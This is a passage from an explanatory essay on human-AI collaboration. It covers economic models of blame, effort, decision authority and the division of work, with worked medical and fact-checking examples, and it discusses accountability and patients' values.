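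The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on what lies behind it. This fails when people and the AI share evidence. In the extreme case, a doctor has exactly the same evidence as an AI and uses it equally well. If the AI's estimate is 50% because the evidence is balanced, she will be right half the time. But if the hospital hides the AI's findings and shows her 50% for a mix of certainly ill and certainly healthy patients, she can tell them apart from her own evidence. She will then always be right, so *V*(0.5) would have to be both 50% and 100%.

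In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, and the predictions were accurate overall. The clearest error was for people without AI, who scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray will often share more evidence than the people and AI in this experiment did, so a hospital should test an arrangement before relying on the curve.

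### When a weaker AI gives better decisions

A more accurate AI can make joint decisions worse if the person deciding cares about more than getting the answer right. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) describes a decision maker who wants to be right but would also like the AI to be wrong. The AI's error makes him look superior if he is right and lets him share the blame if he is wrong.

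Suppose that 60% of scans come from healthy patients, and that a doctor working alone reads 80% of scans correctly, whether or not the patient is ill. The doctor counts a correct reading as +1, an error that the AI also made as −1, and an error that the AI didn't make as −3. Doctors would have a reason to think this way, because the mock juries judged radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI had flagged.

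If an AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, the doctor does best to call a scan abnormal only when both of them think it is, which makes the final reading right 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy rises slightly above 75%, the doctor does best to copy it every time. When the AI says "abnormal" and the doctor sees nothing, the scan is still about twice as likely to be healthy as abnormal, but the doctor has too much to lose by being wrong when the AI is right. Accuracy therefore falls from 81% to 75%, which is worse than the doctor's own 80%. The AI would have to improve to 81% to make up the loss.

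The final reading can also get worse when the doctor gets better. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the doctor counts being right alone as +3 and being wrong alone as −1. A doctor who is right slightly less than 75% of the time combines both opinions, and the final reading is right 81% of the time. A doctor who is right slightly more than 75% of the time ignores the AI in the hope of outdoing it, and accuracy drops to 75%.

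Lagziel and Tsodikovich assume that the doctor knows both accuracies, reasons perfectly and makes errors independent of the AI's. Real doctors differ in how much they fear blame, so a hospital would probably see a gradual loss instead of a sudden drop. The hospital can avoid the problem without using a worse AI, because both drops disappear if the extra reward for being right alone equals the extra penalty for being wrong alone.

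Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by considering human effort. An employer may prefer the AI's choices because they better fit its aims, but still need a person to study the options. If the person's effort matters enough, the employer is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

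Aghion and Tirole's equations can illustrate this. Suppose a doctor finds the right treatment for 80% of patients when she knows that her work will always count, and that she and the AI fail independently. If the AI has priority, the clinic uses her work only when the AI finds nothing, and her success rate falls in proportion. If she has priority, the AI's answer is a backup. Her success rate then falls only half as fast if she cares half as much about the AI's successes as about her own.

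| Patients for whom the AI finds the right treatment | Total success if the AI has priority | Total success if the doctor has priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 94.4% |

Giving the AI priority makes the clinic worse off until the AI succeeds with 75% of patients. Giving the doctor priority works better at every AI success rate, because she makes more effort. But if the treatments she favours were worth 10% less to the clinic than the AI's, the AI should have priority once it succeeds with 90% of patients.

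How much this matters depends on how strongly people cut their effort. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced effort by only 9 to 11% on three measures, such as time spent, and barely affected the quality of people's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%. A deliberately weaker AI would have made the fact-checkers worse, but it might have helped the recruiters. (Bastani and Cachon's reason for sometimes choosing a less reliable AI is different, and concerns the cost of paying people to check.)

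### Workers and problem solvers

Most organisations divide work among many people, so a better AI can change what each of them does. The economist Luis Garicano introduced a model of this division of work in 2000. In it, workers pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", which saves the solvers' time for the hard problems. If workers solve 80% of their problems, and a solver spends a tenth as long as a worker on each of the rest, one solver can support 50 workers.

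Firms need this arrangement because much knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't write it down as rules. Nobody can tell in advance who can solve a given problem, so someone has to try it first.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. It distinguishes autonomous AI, which can work on its own or help others, from AI that can only advise.

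| Type of AI | What changes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with a worker's knowledge | AI takes over routine work, and some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous, with a solver's knowledge | AI helps with hard problems, and some solvers return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Advice only | People do the routine work with AI help | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

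Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore lower output, though it would also reduce inequality. The model assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so human time limits production.

In this first model, knowledge varies along a single scale, so an expert can solve every problem that a worker can. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) instead considers problems that require two kinds of knowledge, one where AI is ahead and one where people are. The AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. The effect of improving the AI's weaker kind of knowledge depends on whether the AI can pass on partial work for the person to build on.

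Suppose the AI solves 60 of every 100 problems and passes the other 40 to a person. The person can solve 20 of these alone. Another 16 need one kind of knowledge from the AI and another kind from the person, and 4 are too hard for both together. The AI then improves and solves 20 more, including 5 that the person could have solved alone and 15 that had needed both.

| Problems the AI passes on, out of 100 | Before | After |
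|---|---|---|
| Person can solve alone | 20 | 15 |
| Needs both kinds of knowledge | 16 | 1 |
| Too hard for both | 4 | 4 |
| Person's success rate without partial work | 50% | 75% |
| Person's success rate with partial work | 90% | 80% |

Before the AI improved, a person who received only the problem from it wasted half their time on failures. Now they succeed three times in four, so an hour of their work is worth more. If the AI also passes on its partial work, the pair could solve all 20 of the problems that the AI now solves alone even before the improvement, and an hour of the person's work is now worth less. The same improvement in AI can therefore raise or lower a person's wages, depending on what the two can communicate.

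This also complicates the usual comparison between a human-AI pair and the AI alone, because the pair's lead can shrink without human work losing value. Without partial work, the person's contribution falls from 20 problems in every 100 to 15, but each person now supports twice as many machines and solves more problems per hour.

Both of Ide and Talamàs's models assume that an AI recognises when it has failed to solve a problem and passes the problem on. That is realistic when a program crashes or a proof fails verification, but not when an AI confidently gives a wrong diagnosis and so keeps a case it should have passed to a doctor.

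### Accountability and values

A society might want people to make certain decisions even if AI would make them more accurately. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the final say on every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the best arrangement, and the predicted loss with GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points. The loss would probably be larger in a field where an AI is far past the automation threshold.

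Accountability is one reason to accept this drawback. A harmed patient may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it, and a doctor can lose her reputation or licence. But holding her responsible makes little sense if she has only formal authority. If she can't judge the AI's recommendations and has two minutes for each, her signature gives the patient someone to blame without providing any more protection.

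Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that buying AI from an outside company separates accountability from control in another way. Managers answer for their decisions, but the company that trained the AI has already influenced which recommendations it will make. Park used 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, to test whether changing the context could reverse a model's recommendation. Recommendations from Meta's Llama were much harder to reverse after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Those from commercial OpenAI and Anthropic models were at least as hard to reverse. The training also changed which groups Llama favoured, such as customers or shareholders, but did not make it neutral.

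Only the comparison between the two versions of Llama isolates the effect of training. Some rigidity is also desirable. For example, a hospital should want an AI that refuses to recommend hiding a surgical error, however much pressure the manager describes. But the hospital did not choose where the AI is rigid, and better prompts may not change that. A person with real authority can still weigh the interests differently.

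Aghion and Tirole give another reason to leave some decisions with the people affected. Setting effort aside, they find that authority should go to whoever has more at stake in getting their own way. A patient, for example, has far more at stake than the hospital in whether to accept a risky operation.

The patient can make that choice without knowing more medicine than the AI. If *c* is the harm from an unnecessary operation and *m* the harm from leaving the disease untreated, operating is better when the probability of disease is above

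*c* / (*c* + *m*).

The AI can estimate the probability of disease, while the patient decides how bad each outcome would be. If the probability is 20%, a patient who thinks leaving the disease untreated would be six times as bad as an unnecessary operation should have the operation, but one who thinks it would be only twice as bad should not. Two patients with the same scan result can therefore make different choices without either being wrong.

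This division of labour works only if the AI estimates what the patient wants to know. The hospital tool that used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need had a value judgement built into its scores, and a doctor who saw only the score could not have corrected for it.
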